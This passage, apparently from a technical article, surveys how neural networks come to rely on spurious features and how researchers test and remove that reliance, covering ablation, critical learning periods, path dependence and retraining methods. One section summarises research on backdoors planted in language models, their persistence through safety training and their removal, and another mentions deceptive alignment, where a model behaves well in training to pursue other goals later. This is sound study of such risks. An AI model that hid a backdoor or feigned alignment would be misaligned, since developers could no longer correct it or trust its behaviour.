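These precautions are for finding out what a component does. If a developer plans to delete a scaffold, the deployed network will receive the same unusual values as the network in the test, so the measured drop in performance is the one that deletion would immediately cause.

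### When ablation understates a component's role

Other parts of a network can also compensate for an ablation, so the drop in score can understate what the ablated component normally contributes. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and when a researcher ablates it, another part increases its own contribution from 0 to 2. The score then falls by only 1.

Researchers call this self-repair. A well-known case involves attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer of a transformer. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, "name mover" heads supply the missing name in sentences such as "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed the salt to". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts that when researchers ablate the name movers, backup heads become active, and heads that normally make the right name less likely have less effect. Researchers found similar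 compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this is not always repair, because another part of the intact model may already be opposing the component. Suppose the component adds 3 and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 2. Ablating the component removes both contributions, so the score again falls by 1, but no other part has replaced what the component contributed. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to record the other parts' contributions before the ablation as well as after it, since a dormant backup starts near 0 and the counterweight starts at −2.

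If a developer ablates the main detector of a spurious cue, the network could still use the cue through a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a way to look for these backups.

 

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads by removing the primary heads first, then ablating each remaining head and measuring how much its effect has grown. In GPT-2 Small, which has eight known backup heads, ordinary ablation of one head at a time ranked a backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The conditional method did so 94% of the time.

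In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) searched for whole backup circuits, sets of connections that could together replace the original ones. Their task concerns whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". In GPT-2 Small and three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the difference in the model's preferences between such sentences. They ablated connections by inserting activations from the contrasting sentence.

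Ablating the 20 most important connections left less than 10% of the effect in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least 58%. The researchers then deleted the entire circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The best replacement circuit reproduced less than 0.05% of the effect in every model. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best replacement reached 5.6%.

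This is good evidence against a compact backup that the same search method could find. Punzo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more connections, or one that a different objective or dataset would reveal. We also can't infer from this result how often backups exist for spurious features, because recognizing animacy is an ability that a language model ought to have.

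### Locating a shortcut by layer

Knowing which layers sustain a dependency helps a developer decide what to retrain. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured this by training networks in which some layers learned from clean data and others from skewed data. They used three image tasks: Waterbirds, CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit in the corner as the cue, and CelebA photographs in which gender predicts hair colour. In the clean data, the cue carried no information about the label. To make the skewed data for the main experiments, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with ones where the cue matched the label.

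They divided each network into six blocks of layers, from input to output, and separated two effects. Early blocks encode the spurious feature if giving them clean training reduces the errors of a network whose later blocks still learn from skewed data:

encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

Early blocks forget the core feature if errors remain even when the later blocks learn from clean data:

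forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − error(all clean)

All errors are on clean test images. The differently trained blocks learn side by side, so that the later ones can adapt to the earlier ones as in ordinary training. By moving the dividing line one block at a time, the researchers obtained the amount that each block adds. These are the results for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, as percentages of the total rise in error that the skewed data caused:

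| Task | Effect | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digits | Encoding | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| | Forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Waterbirds | Encoding | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| | Forgetting | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| CelebA | Encoding | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
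| | Forgetting | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

Encoding generally happens earlier than forgetting, which is concentrated in the last block, a single linear layer. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for this layer's failure. The 68.6 for Waterbirds means that training only the last layer on clean data, and every earlier block on skewed data, removed about 69% of the extra error. Most of the information about the birds was therefore still available, but the last layer had failed to use it. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues repaired a Waterbirds network by retraining only that layer.

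Where a network encodes the cue varies with the task and architecture. On CelebA, all four architectures tested encoded it mainly in the fifth block, perhaps because gender is a more abstract feature than a digit in the corner. On the digit task, DeiT-Ti encoded the cue mostly in blocks 2 and 3, while VGG-11, an older convolutional network, added 72% in block 4. Task and architecture together accounted for more than 80% of the variation in location. For forgetting, the frequency of the cue and the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered more.

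No single block was responsible for the encoding or the forgetting. When the researchers gave DeiT-Ti one clean block at a time on the digit task, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to about 151%, so their effects overlapped. Their contributions to forgetting added up to only about 3%, so forgetting depended on several blocks acting together. A developer probably won't find one layer to fix.

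Tsoy and Konstantinov used these measurements to predict how much a network would improve if they changed the learning rate of particular blocks. Their regression explained 36% of the variation in improvement for learning rate increases and 54% for decreases, but almost none for changes in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The method requires a clean version of the data and many training runs, so it is better suited to research than to diagnosing a finished model. For a finished classifier, retraining the last layer on balanced data tests whether the earlier layers still carry the core feature, and it takes much less computation.

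### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio in the data | The cue predicts the label | Whether the model uses it |
| Screening on misleading cases | The model makes more of the expected mistakes when the cue is present | Whether the cue causes them |
| Editing the input | The edit changes the model's answers | Whether the edit altered something else, and which parts of the network respond |
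| Ablating a component | The network performs worse with that replacement value | Whether it lacks information or is reacting to an unnatural value |
| Searching again after ablation | A backup exists | How much the intact network uses it |
| Retraining blocks on clean or skewed data | Which blocks contribute to the shortcut in that setting | Whether the same holds for another task or architecture |

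In all of these tests, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a small sample, a badly chosen contrast or a backup component can hide a real dependency. But disagreement between tests can be informative. If editing the cue in the input changes the answers but ablating the suspected detector doesn't, the network probably detects the cue elsewhere too. If zero ablation of a component harms performance much more than resampling its output does, the network may depend more on the constant part of that output than on the information it carries.

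## Whether further training entrenches a dependency

A dependency that survives more training is not necessarily entrenched, though researchers sometimes call it that. The mushroom classifier, for example, may keep relying on rulers because later photographs still show them only beside poisonous mushrooms. Its dependency is then unchallenged, because nothing in the data contradicts it. If the dependency survives even though later photographs also show rulers beside edible mushrooms, it is resistant. It is entrenched only if a network that has trained with the rulers for longer needs more retraining to stop using them.

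An unchallenged dependency may disappear as soon as the developer changes the data. A resistant one needs a stronger method, but waiting doesn't make it harder to remove. Removal is urgent only when a dependency is becoming entrenched, because further training then makes it harder to remove.

### Removing the component at different times

To test for entrenchment, a developer trains a network with the component in place and saves copies along the way. The developer then removes the component from each copy, retrains every copy for the same number of steps and measures the lasting gaps. If the dependency is entrenched, later removal leaves a larger gap. These invented figures show lasting gaps, in percentage points, for three networks:

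| Component removed at | Easy to remove | Hard to remove, not entrenched | Entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 20,000 steps | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 80,000 steps | 2 | 12 | 25 |

A developer who removed the component only at 80,000 steps would find gaps of 12 and 25 points in the two right-hand columns, but couldn't tell which network had become harder to repair.

Other effects can make late removal look worse than it is. Training programs usually lower the learning rate over time, so a late copy that resumes at its old rate barely changes its weights. Every copy should retrain at the same learning rate. A network may also get worse at learning anything new as training continues, whatever component it trained with. To check for this, the developer can train a second network without the component for just as long, then train it on an unfamiliar task of similar difficulty.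 Recording accuracy throughout retraining also helps, because a network that recovers slowly can have the same final score as one that never will.

### When nothing contradicts the dependency

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) follows one suspicious attention head through fine-tuning. The network, ViT-Base/16, had been trained on ordinary photographs. It divides each image into 196 square patches and has 144 attention heads. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for heads that concentrate on very few patches, and one in layer 8 stood out. On a chest X-ray with text in the top-left corner, it placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of that text. If its attention were spread evenly, each patch would get about 0.5%.

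They counted an X-ray as affected if the head's average attention to the corner patches was more than twice its average attention to the central ones. Of their 200 X-rays, 123 were affected. When they painted over the text with a texture like the surrounding tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% in the affected X-rays and hardly changed in the others.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on X-rays. After five epochs of training only the last two layers and the classifier, 122 of the 123 X-rays were still affected. After 15 epochs of training all twelve layers, 121 were. Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain that annotations and disease rates both differ between hospitals. Reading the text therefore helps the network predict the label, and the loss never penalises it for doing so.

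The researchers also suggest that full fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour, because the share of affected X-rays rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images. But the average ratio of corner to central attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2 over the same period, which suggests the opposite. The experiment couldn't have shown entrenchment anyway, because they never retrained the network on X-rays without annotations. They call this retraining the most important next experiment, and propose using annotated and unannotated datasets of equal size.

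It isn't clear that the head's behaviour amounts to a dependency. Muhumuza and Kalenzi ablated the head in a chest X-ray classifier that other developers had fine-tuned from a vision transformer. The diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 images, about equally often for affected and unaffected ones. Zeroing two more suspicious heads as well doubled the number of changes, but they still weren't concentrated in the affected images. The researchers conclude that many other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier that ignores the annotations. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changed would help to distinguish these explanations, but they report only how painting over it changed the head's attention. If the output doesn't depend on the head, there is no reason for fine-tuning to change the head, whether or not the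 annotations predict disease.

Backdoors provide a cleaner example, because researchers know what they planted. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They then trained the model on clean data in three further stages, using supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning. Their largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

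Presumably, nothing in the clean data penalised the model's response to the trigger, so gradient descent had no error to correct. We would expect the rate to stay nearly constant in that case, so its stability is not evidence that the behaviour would have been hard to remove if the developers had known the trigger and trained against it.

### When later training does contradict the behaviour

In an influential early study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted deceptive or trigger-dependent behaviours in language models, then tried to remove them with several kinds of safety training. One was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), certain behaviours could persist through supervised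 fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

Adversarial training penalises a behaviour only on the inputs that developers find. Suppose a model misbehaves when it reads a particular code word, and also when it reads similar words. Developers find some of the similar words and train the model to behave well on them. The model can reduce its loss by abandoning the behaviour or by learning to distinguish the code word from the similar words. Both solutions give the same loss until the developers find the code word itself. A behaviour that seems to resist adversarial training may therefore never have been penalised on its real trigger.

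Huang and colleagues found that planted behaviours were often much more fragile. They planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that was using software tools to complete tasks. The backdoor worked almost every time the trigger was present and never when it was absent. They then acted as a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it by training on examples where that trigger appears and the model completes the task normally. The defender hopes this also removes the unknown backdoor.

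Planting a second backdoor and then removing it usually removed the original too. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. Sometimes the old trigger still worked but set off the new behaviour. After the defender removed the second backdoor, the original succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. In another version, the defender trained the model to point out the known trigger before continuing its task, and the original's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

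Backdoors were harder to overwrite when a model had several. In models with two to four, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them. But training directly against one of the original backdoors also brought 52 of the 60 others measured below 5%. Whether the others survived depended partly on which backdoor was removed, since removing one with a particular kind of trigger affected them much less.

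In all of these backdoors, the model announced that it had noticed a trigger, then performed the planted action. Because they were so similar, they may have relied on many of the same internal mechanisms, which would help to explain why training against one affected the rest. More varied backdoors might not disappear together. The experiments also used only one model and one testing environment. Huang and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, including some that attackers had designed to survive it.

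The training also may not have erased everything inside the model. In one example, words associated with the old trigger were still among the top ten promoted by some intermediate layers after the removal, although the model's response was normal. Fine-tuning can change what a model does while leaving much of the underlying mechanism unchanged. This also matters when developers retrain a model to stop it using a spurious feature.

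Planted behaviours may differ from dependencies that arise by accident. A backdoor is inactive on almost all inputs, so ordinary training rarely changes it. A classifier that relies on backgrounds uses them on every photograph and makes a visible error whenever one is misleading, which should make the dependency easier to correct through training. But backgrounds may also help the classifier predict correctly throughout training, which would reinforce its reliance on them. None of these backdoor experiments varied how long the behaviour had been in place before removal began, so they don't test entrenchment.

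### Critical learning periods

The closest thing to a direct test is an older experiment with blurred photographs, reported in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017). It tested whether image classifiers have critical periods like those in animals, which are stages of development when a temporary problem can cause permanent harm. For example, kittens that grow up with one eye covered may never see normally with it.

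They used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, and blurred them by shrinking each one to 8 pixels and enlarging it again. Each network trained on the blurred photographs for a chosen number of epochs and then on the sharp ones for another 160, so all the networks had the same amount of training on sharp photographs, however long the blur had lasted.

The network recovered if the researchers removed the blur early, but if they waited beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of a network trained without blur. The lasting gap was therefore larger when they removed the blur later.

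A falling learning rate can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when Achille and colleagues kept the rate constant, though over a longer period. It also appeared with other network designs and another optimiser. Wasted training time can't fully explain it either. When the researchers replaced the early photographs with random noise, the network learned nothing useful about images, but the lasting harm was smaller than with blur. The blurred photographs had apparently taught the network to do without fine detail, and it had trouble unlearning this afterwards.

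Some changes did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs or consistently swapped labels recovered after the researchers corrected the data. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures, so most of what the early layers learn remains useful. Entrenchment therefore depends on whether the network failed to develop something it later needs, not just on how long it trained under the wrong conditions.

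Achille and colleagues applied 40 epochs of blur at different points in training to separate the effect of its timing from that of its length. Final performance suffered most when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly. Later blur had little or no effect. By analogy, a component that developers add to an already capable model may be easier to remove than one that was there from the start, even if both were present for equally long. This analogy needs a separate test, because a spurious cue adds information whereas blur removes it.

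The researchers also tracked how strongly the network's output depended on its weights, using the trace of a quantity called the Fisher information:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, with y drawn from the network's own predictions. The trace is large if small changes to the weights would greatly change those predictions. It rose quickly at the start of normal training and later fell, and blur did the most harm when it was high. In a network that started on blurred images, the last layers dominated the trace. Removing the blur early allowed the intermediate layers to take over, but removing it late barely changed the balance. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that a high trace makes a network vulnerable.

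Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, offer a way to estimate when a critical period ends. They measure how far the weights have turned away from their starting values:

distance = 1 − (θ₀ · θₜ) / (‖θ₀‖ ‖θₜ‖)

This distance rises steeply at first and then levels off. The researchers mark the end of the period where the slope falls to 45 degrees on a graph with normalised axes. When they stopped using extra altered copies of the training images after that point, training time fell by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. But a dependency doesn't necessarily become permanent when extra copies stop helping, so a developer would need to test removal directly before treating that point as a deadline for removing a component.

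### Why early training can leave a lasting mark

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect in networks simple enough to analyse. A linear network only multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. These matrices could be collapsed into one, so extra layers change how the network learns but not what it can compute.

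The network had to fill in a table with 100 rows and 100 columns after seeing 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. Such a table could hold the ratings that 100 people give to 100 films. Each table was the sum of a few simple patterns, such as "these people like these films", and the number of patterns is the table's rank. The network trained first on a table of rank 10, then on one of rank 5. The longer it had trained on the first table, the worse it predicted the hidden entries of the second, even after 30,000 further epochs. The effect was larger in networks with three layers than in those with two, and networks with one layer didn't show it.

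The reason is that a deep linear network strengthens patterns at very unequal speeds. For a network with D layers that starts from small weights, the strength σ of a pattern changes at the rate

dσ/dt = D · σ^(2 − 2/D) · g

where g is the push from the loss on that pattern. With one layer, the exponent is zero and strength makes no difference. With two layers, a pattern of strength 1 responds 100 times as fast as one of strength 0.01 to the same push. With three layers, it responds about 464 times as fast. Normally this helps, because the network learns the few important patterns before it can pick up the rest. But a network that has already learned ten patterns can quickly adjust all ten to fit the new table, when only five are needed. It then matches the entries it has seen and gets the hidden ones wrong. In one set of runs, switching before about epoch 10,000 avoided this, because the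 network hadn't yet learned many patterns.

Starting with a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm. The harm also disappeared when the network was given 3,000 or 4,000 entries. The number of adjustable values helps explain why. A table of rank 10 has 10 × (100 + 100 − 10) = 1,900 of them, almost enough to fit 2,000 entries whatever the true pattern is, but far too few to fit 4,000. With 4,000 entries, the leftover patterns cause errors that training can correct.

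So the harm in this model grew with the length of early training, but only because the later data didn't contradict what was left over. Extra epochs on the same 2,000 entries could not supply the missing information. A developer who finds that late removal has failed should try more varied data without the component, not just more passes through the same data, before concluding the dependency is permanent.

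The same paper also models a network with two parallel pathways whose outputs add up. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked learning in one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature and continued to supply all of them afterwards. Deleting that dominant pathway would then have removed every feature. Blocking one pathway late in training had almost no effect. The total output was correct in every case, so nothing in training pushed the pathways to divide the features between them.

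But the blocked pathway could still learn. In another run, the researchers permanently disabled one feature in the dominant pathway, and the pathway they had blocked for the first 200 epochs then learned that feature. As in the two-weight model described earlier, the only obstacle to learning had been that no error was left to correct.

Experiments with real scaffolds have had mixed results. When the scaffold was removed late in training, Yang and colleagues' recall networks barely recovered, but Gelberg and colleagues' language model recovered quickly.

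### When a network stops learning

Late removal can also fail because the network has become worse at learning in general, which is called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because the network may still perform its old tasks well. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that gradient descent can't escape two kinds of trap.

The simpler case is a unit that training can no longer change. Many networks use units that compute max(0, w · x + b). If the bias b is so negative that the sum is below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to w or b then don't affect the output, so the gradients for w and b are zero and training never updates them, whatever the new task is.

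The other trap occurs when two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights. They produce the same output and receive the same error signal, so gradient descent gives them the same update and they remain identical. A layer of 100 units that consists of 50 such pairs can only compute what 50 units could. Neither changing the data nor switching to Adam, a common optimiser, separates the units.

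To test this, Joudaki and colleagues enlarged trained networks by copying their units, then kept training them. In simple networks, the copies stayed together under ordinary gradient descent, but adding a little random noise to a single update was enough to start separating them. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also worked. In vision transformers, the copies separated after a small disturbance but didn't move far apart.

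The networks in these experiments started exactly in a trap, while networks in normal use may only come close to one. Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes networks towards such traps, because compressing features helps them generalise but also makes their units more alike.

Loss of plasticity differs from entrenchment of a particular dependency because it could make every late removal harder. If a network has many frozen or duplicate units, adding noise or dropout during retraining may help more than searching for the parts that respond to the component. Comparing the network with the control described earlier, which trains for just as long without the component, can distinguish the two problems.

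### Core features can grow beside the cue

A network can still learn the core feature after learning a cue, so longer training is not necessarily harmful. In artificial-data experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the two developed in largely separate parts of the network. Some neurons had large weights on the cue and kept them, while others started with no clear focus and gradually came to respond to the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in image classifiers by retraining the last layer twice, once to predict the cue and once to predict the core feature. Few neurons had large weights in both versions.

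The network can therefore learn the core feature without first losing its detector for the cue. Longer training with the cue present can even reduce the errors that a misleading cue causes. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model was far more accurate on its worst group when fully trained than after one epoch. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy most when they did it early, before the network had learned to rely on the core feature on its own.

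Whether the network keeps representing the cue depends on how well the cue predicts the label. When the cue agreed with the label only about 60% of the time, its representation faded as the core feature developed. When the correlation was stronger, the representation remained, even with a penalty on large weights.

The loss function helps to explain this. Let c be the margin that the core feature contributes and s the margin that the cue contributes. The total is c + s when the cue is right and c − s when it is misleading. If the cue is misleading in a share q of examples, the average loss is

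(1 − q) log(1 + e^−(c + s)) + q log(1 + e^−(c − s))

Before the network learns the core feature, c is zero and the best value of s is log((1 − q)/q), which is 2.94 when q is 5%. As c grows, the best value of s falls towards half of that, or 1.47. (Qiu and colleagues write that it falls to zero in the limit, but minimising their loss gives half the initial value.) Some use of the cue therefore always lowers the loss. With c at 4, however, the best s is about 1.5, so the network still uses the cue but gets the answer right even when the cue is misleading.

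This arrangement could lead to entrenchment in one way. Qiu and colleagues show that a neuron receives no gradient towards the core feature if each of its weights on the cue is larger than all its weights on the core feature combined. Such neurons can no longer learn the core feature. A large network has plenty of other neurons, but a small one might run out. Qiu and colleagues suggest this as a consequence of their analysis but don't demonstrate it.

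### The debate over path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have debated a broader version of this question. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When it is high, a small change early in training can alter how the finished model behaves in unfamiliar situations, whereas when it is low, different ways of training produce much the same result. Hebbar and Hubinger take no side and ask for experiments.

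A dependency can be path-dependent without being entrenched. Suppose chance determines in the first 100 steps whether a network relies on shape or colour, and the network keeps relying on that feature afterwards. The outcome is highly path-dependent. But if switching the network to the other feature is equally hard at step 1,000 and step 100,000, the training in between has not entrenched the dependency.

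The best argument for high path dependence rests on how features form. A feature that appears early can reduce the gradient for others that would do the same job, as in gradient starvation. A feature that needs several parts is hard to build if none of the parts helps alone, as with XOR. The model may therefore end up relying on an alternative that formed early, even if it is worse in the long run. Readers of the post added that reinforcement learning often gives quite different results when only the random starting values change. This isn't surprising, because a policy's actions determine what it experiences next, so an early behavior can keep it from ever encountering the situations that would correct it. The results with blurred photographs also support high path dependence.

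The strongest argument for low path dependence is that late changes in training can erase early differences. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, sometimes suddenly, learns the general rule. If the general rule replaces whatever came before it, the early history hardly matters. One reader cited induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it last time. They form suddenly and at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another reader argued that training results already replicate too well for path dependence to be strong. Many tasks may also have one best solution, with so many routes to it that few networks get stuck.

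High path dependence is easier to prove than low. A researcher can prove that the training details mattered by finding two finished models that behave differently, but to prove that the details didn't matter, they would have to show that the models agree on practically every input, including those nobody has thought to test.

The answer affects when developers should look for dependencies. If early features usually last, developers can learn about the finished model by testing it halfway through training, and fixing a problem then is worthwhile. If later training reorganises the network, they may learn little from that test. Hebbar and Hubinger are particularly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue different goals later. Many arguments about how likely this is assume a particular degree of path dependence, although Hubinger has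 argued that training would favour deception whether path dependence is high or low.

One reader objected to asking whether the world as a whole has high or low path dependence, because it probably differs between training processes. Hebbar and Hubinger's side agreed and added that developers might deliberately choose a process with more or less path dependence. The experiments on dependencies fit this view. In Kleinman and colleagues' tables, the same network kept or lost the effects of its early training depending on how much data it saw later.

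### Inheritance between model generations

Starting again from random weights removes anything that earlier training left in the old ones, but the old model can still influence the new one through its training data. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says that companies often train new language models partly on answers and reasoning that earlier models wrote. They usually select this text because it led to correct solutions, but it can carry other tendencies. In experiments the paper cites, a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. New models also learn from what people write online about older ones, though later training seems to remove most of that influence.

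Forethought considers narrow, easily noticed behaviours fairly simple to correct, because developers can write training examples that contradict them. Broad attitudes may be harder to change. Forethought's argument concerns behaviour in general, so it still needs to be tested whether a specific dependency would pass to a new model in this way. A developer who restarts training to remove a dependency should check whether the new data contains the old model's outputs, and repeat the removal test on the new model.

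## Removing reliance on a spurious feature by retraining

Developers can often remove a spurious dependency without restarting from random weights, the method that takes the most compute. Retraining all or part of the existing network may be enough, as long as the spurious feature no longer helps to lower the training loss. The choice of method depends mainly on whether developers have a label for the feature on every training example, only a small set of examples in which the feature is uninformative, or neither.

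### When every training example has a group label

If a developer knows both the right answer and the spurious feature for each example, they can sort the training data into groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, then minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

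where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on the 95% of photographs with the usual background and 1.5 on the other 5%, while another has losses of 0.25 and 0.4. The first has the lower average, at 0.17 against 0.26, so ordinary training prefers it. Group DRO prefers the second, because the loss of its worst group is 0.4 instead of 1.5.

Sagawa and colleagues give each group g a weight q_g. For each example, their algorithm multiplies the group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It multiplies the example's gradient by the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence. The running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

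But group DRO's objective stops working when a large network fits its training data perfectly, as the ordinary Waterbirds network did. The loss is then close to zero in every group, whether the network has learned to recognise the rare examples or only memorised them. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, restrictions that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

Sagawa and colleagues tried two restrictions. One was a much heavier penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the usual setting for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which gender is the cue for hair colour. The other was to stop training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on new images, in per cent:

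| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Heavy penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Under ordinary training, the restrictions lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't fit every training example keeps its average loss lowest by getting the rare ones wrong. Group DRO removes that incentive. The heavy penalty didn't help BERT on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, but group DRO with early stopping reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

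Accuracy on small groups still tends to be lower for new images than for training images. In the Waterbirds network with the heavy penalty, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. The best value for Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56-image group and 0.03 to that of the largest. Training continues to prioritise the small group even after its loss, without the added term, has fallen below the other groups' losses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

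A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. On images, this came close to the best group DRO networks, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. On MNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, apparently because the network concentrated on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO directly protects only the groups on the developer's list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission can lead group DRO to produce a network that is worse on that group than an ordinarily trained one, unless ordinary training already does as well as possible on the remaining groups. The proof doesn't establish how often this harm occurs, and an incomplete list can still help a good deal. In one of their tests on chest X-rays, they gave group DRO only the patients' race and measured accuracy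 for every combination of race and gender. Accuracy in the worst group was 69.6% with group DRO and 41.7% with ordinary training.

### When there is a small balanced set

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, needs group labels for only a small part of the data. The procedure is:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
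2. Take a separate set of labelled examples. Keep everything from its smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Discard the network's last layer, run the balanced examples through the remaining layers and record the representation of each one.
4. Fit a new last layer to these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty that can set the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.
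5. Do this for ten random balanced draws and average the ten sets of weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Once the researchers had computed the representations, fitting the new layer on a dataset of 1.2 million images took minutes on a single graphics processor.

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, scored 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% on the same datasets. Last-layer retraining was therefore about as good on the two image datasets and somewhat worse on MNLI, which is text.

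Retraining works better when the balanced examples are new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly worse results when they reused training examples, probably because the network had already fitted those examples individually, so even the rare ones were easy to classify from their representations.

A new last layer can work only if the representation already contains the core feature, as the Waterbirds repair showed. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for cases where it doesn't, using stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious cue, above a second picture, the core feature. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a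 car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a new last layer worked for all three kinds of picture.

So retraining only the last layer is likely to fail if the cue is never wrong in training and the core feature is much harder to learn. It can also fall short when the network has learned the core feature only partly. On images in which shape and texture conflict, an ordinary photograph classifier followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer, and was 60.3% for the fully trained network.

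A follow-up study by Izmailov and others, cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, supports the idea that the representations are usually good enough. It found that features from ordinary training were about as useful as those from specialised methods such as group DRO.

### Why clean data can leave the mechanism unchanged

Sometimes a developer's only extra data are examples without the cue, such as X-rays with no text on them. These can be less useful than balanced examples. Suppose a neuron responds both to signs of disease and to text in the corner. On balanced X-rays, relying on the neuron causes errors whenever the text is misleading, so training reduces its weight. On X-rays without text, it causes no such errors, so the network can keep using the neuron and will go wrong again on X-rays with text.

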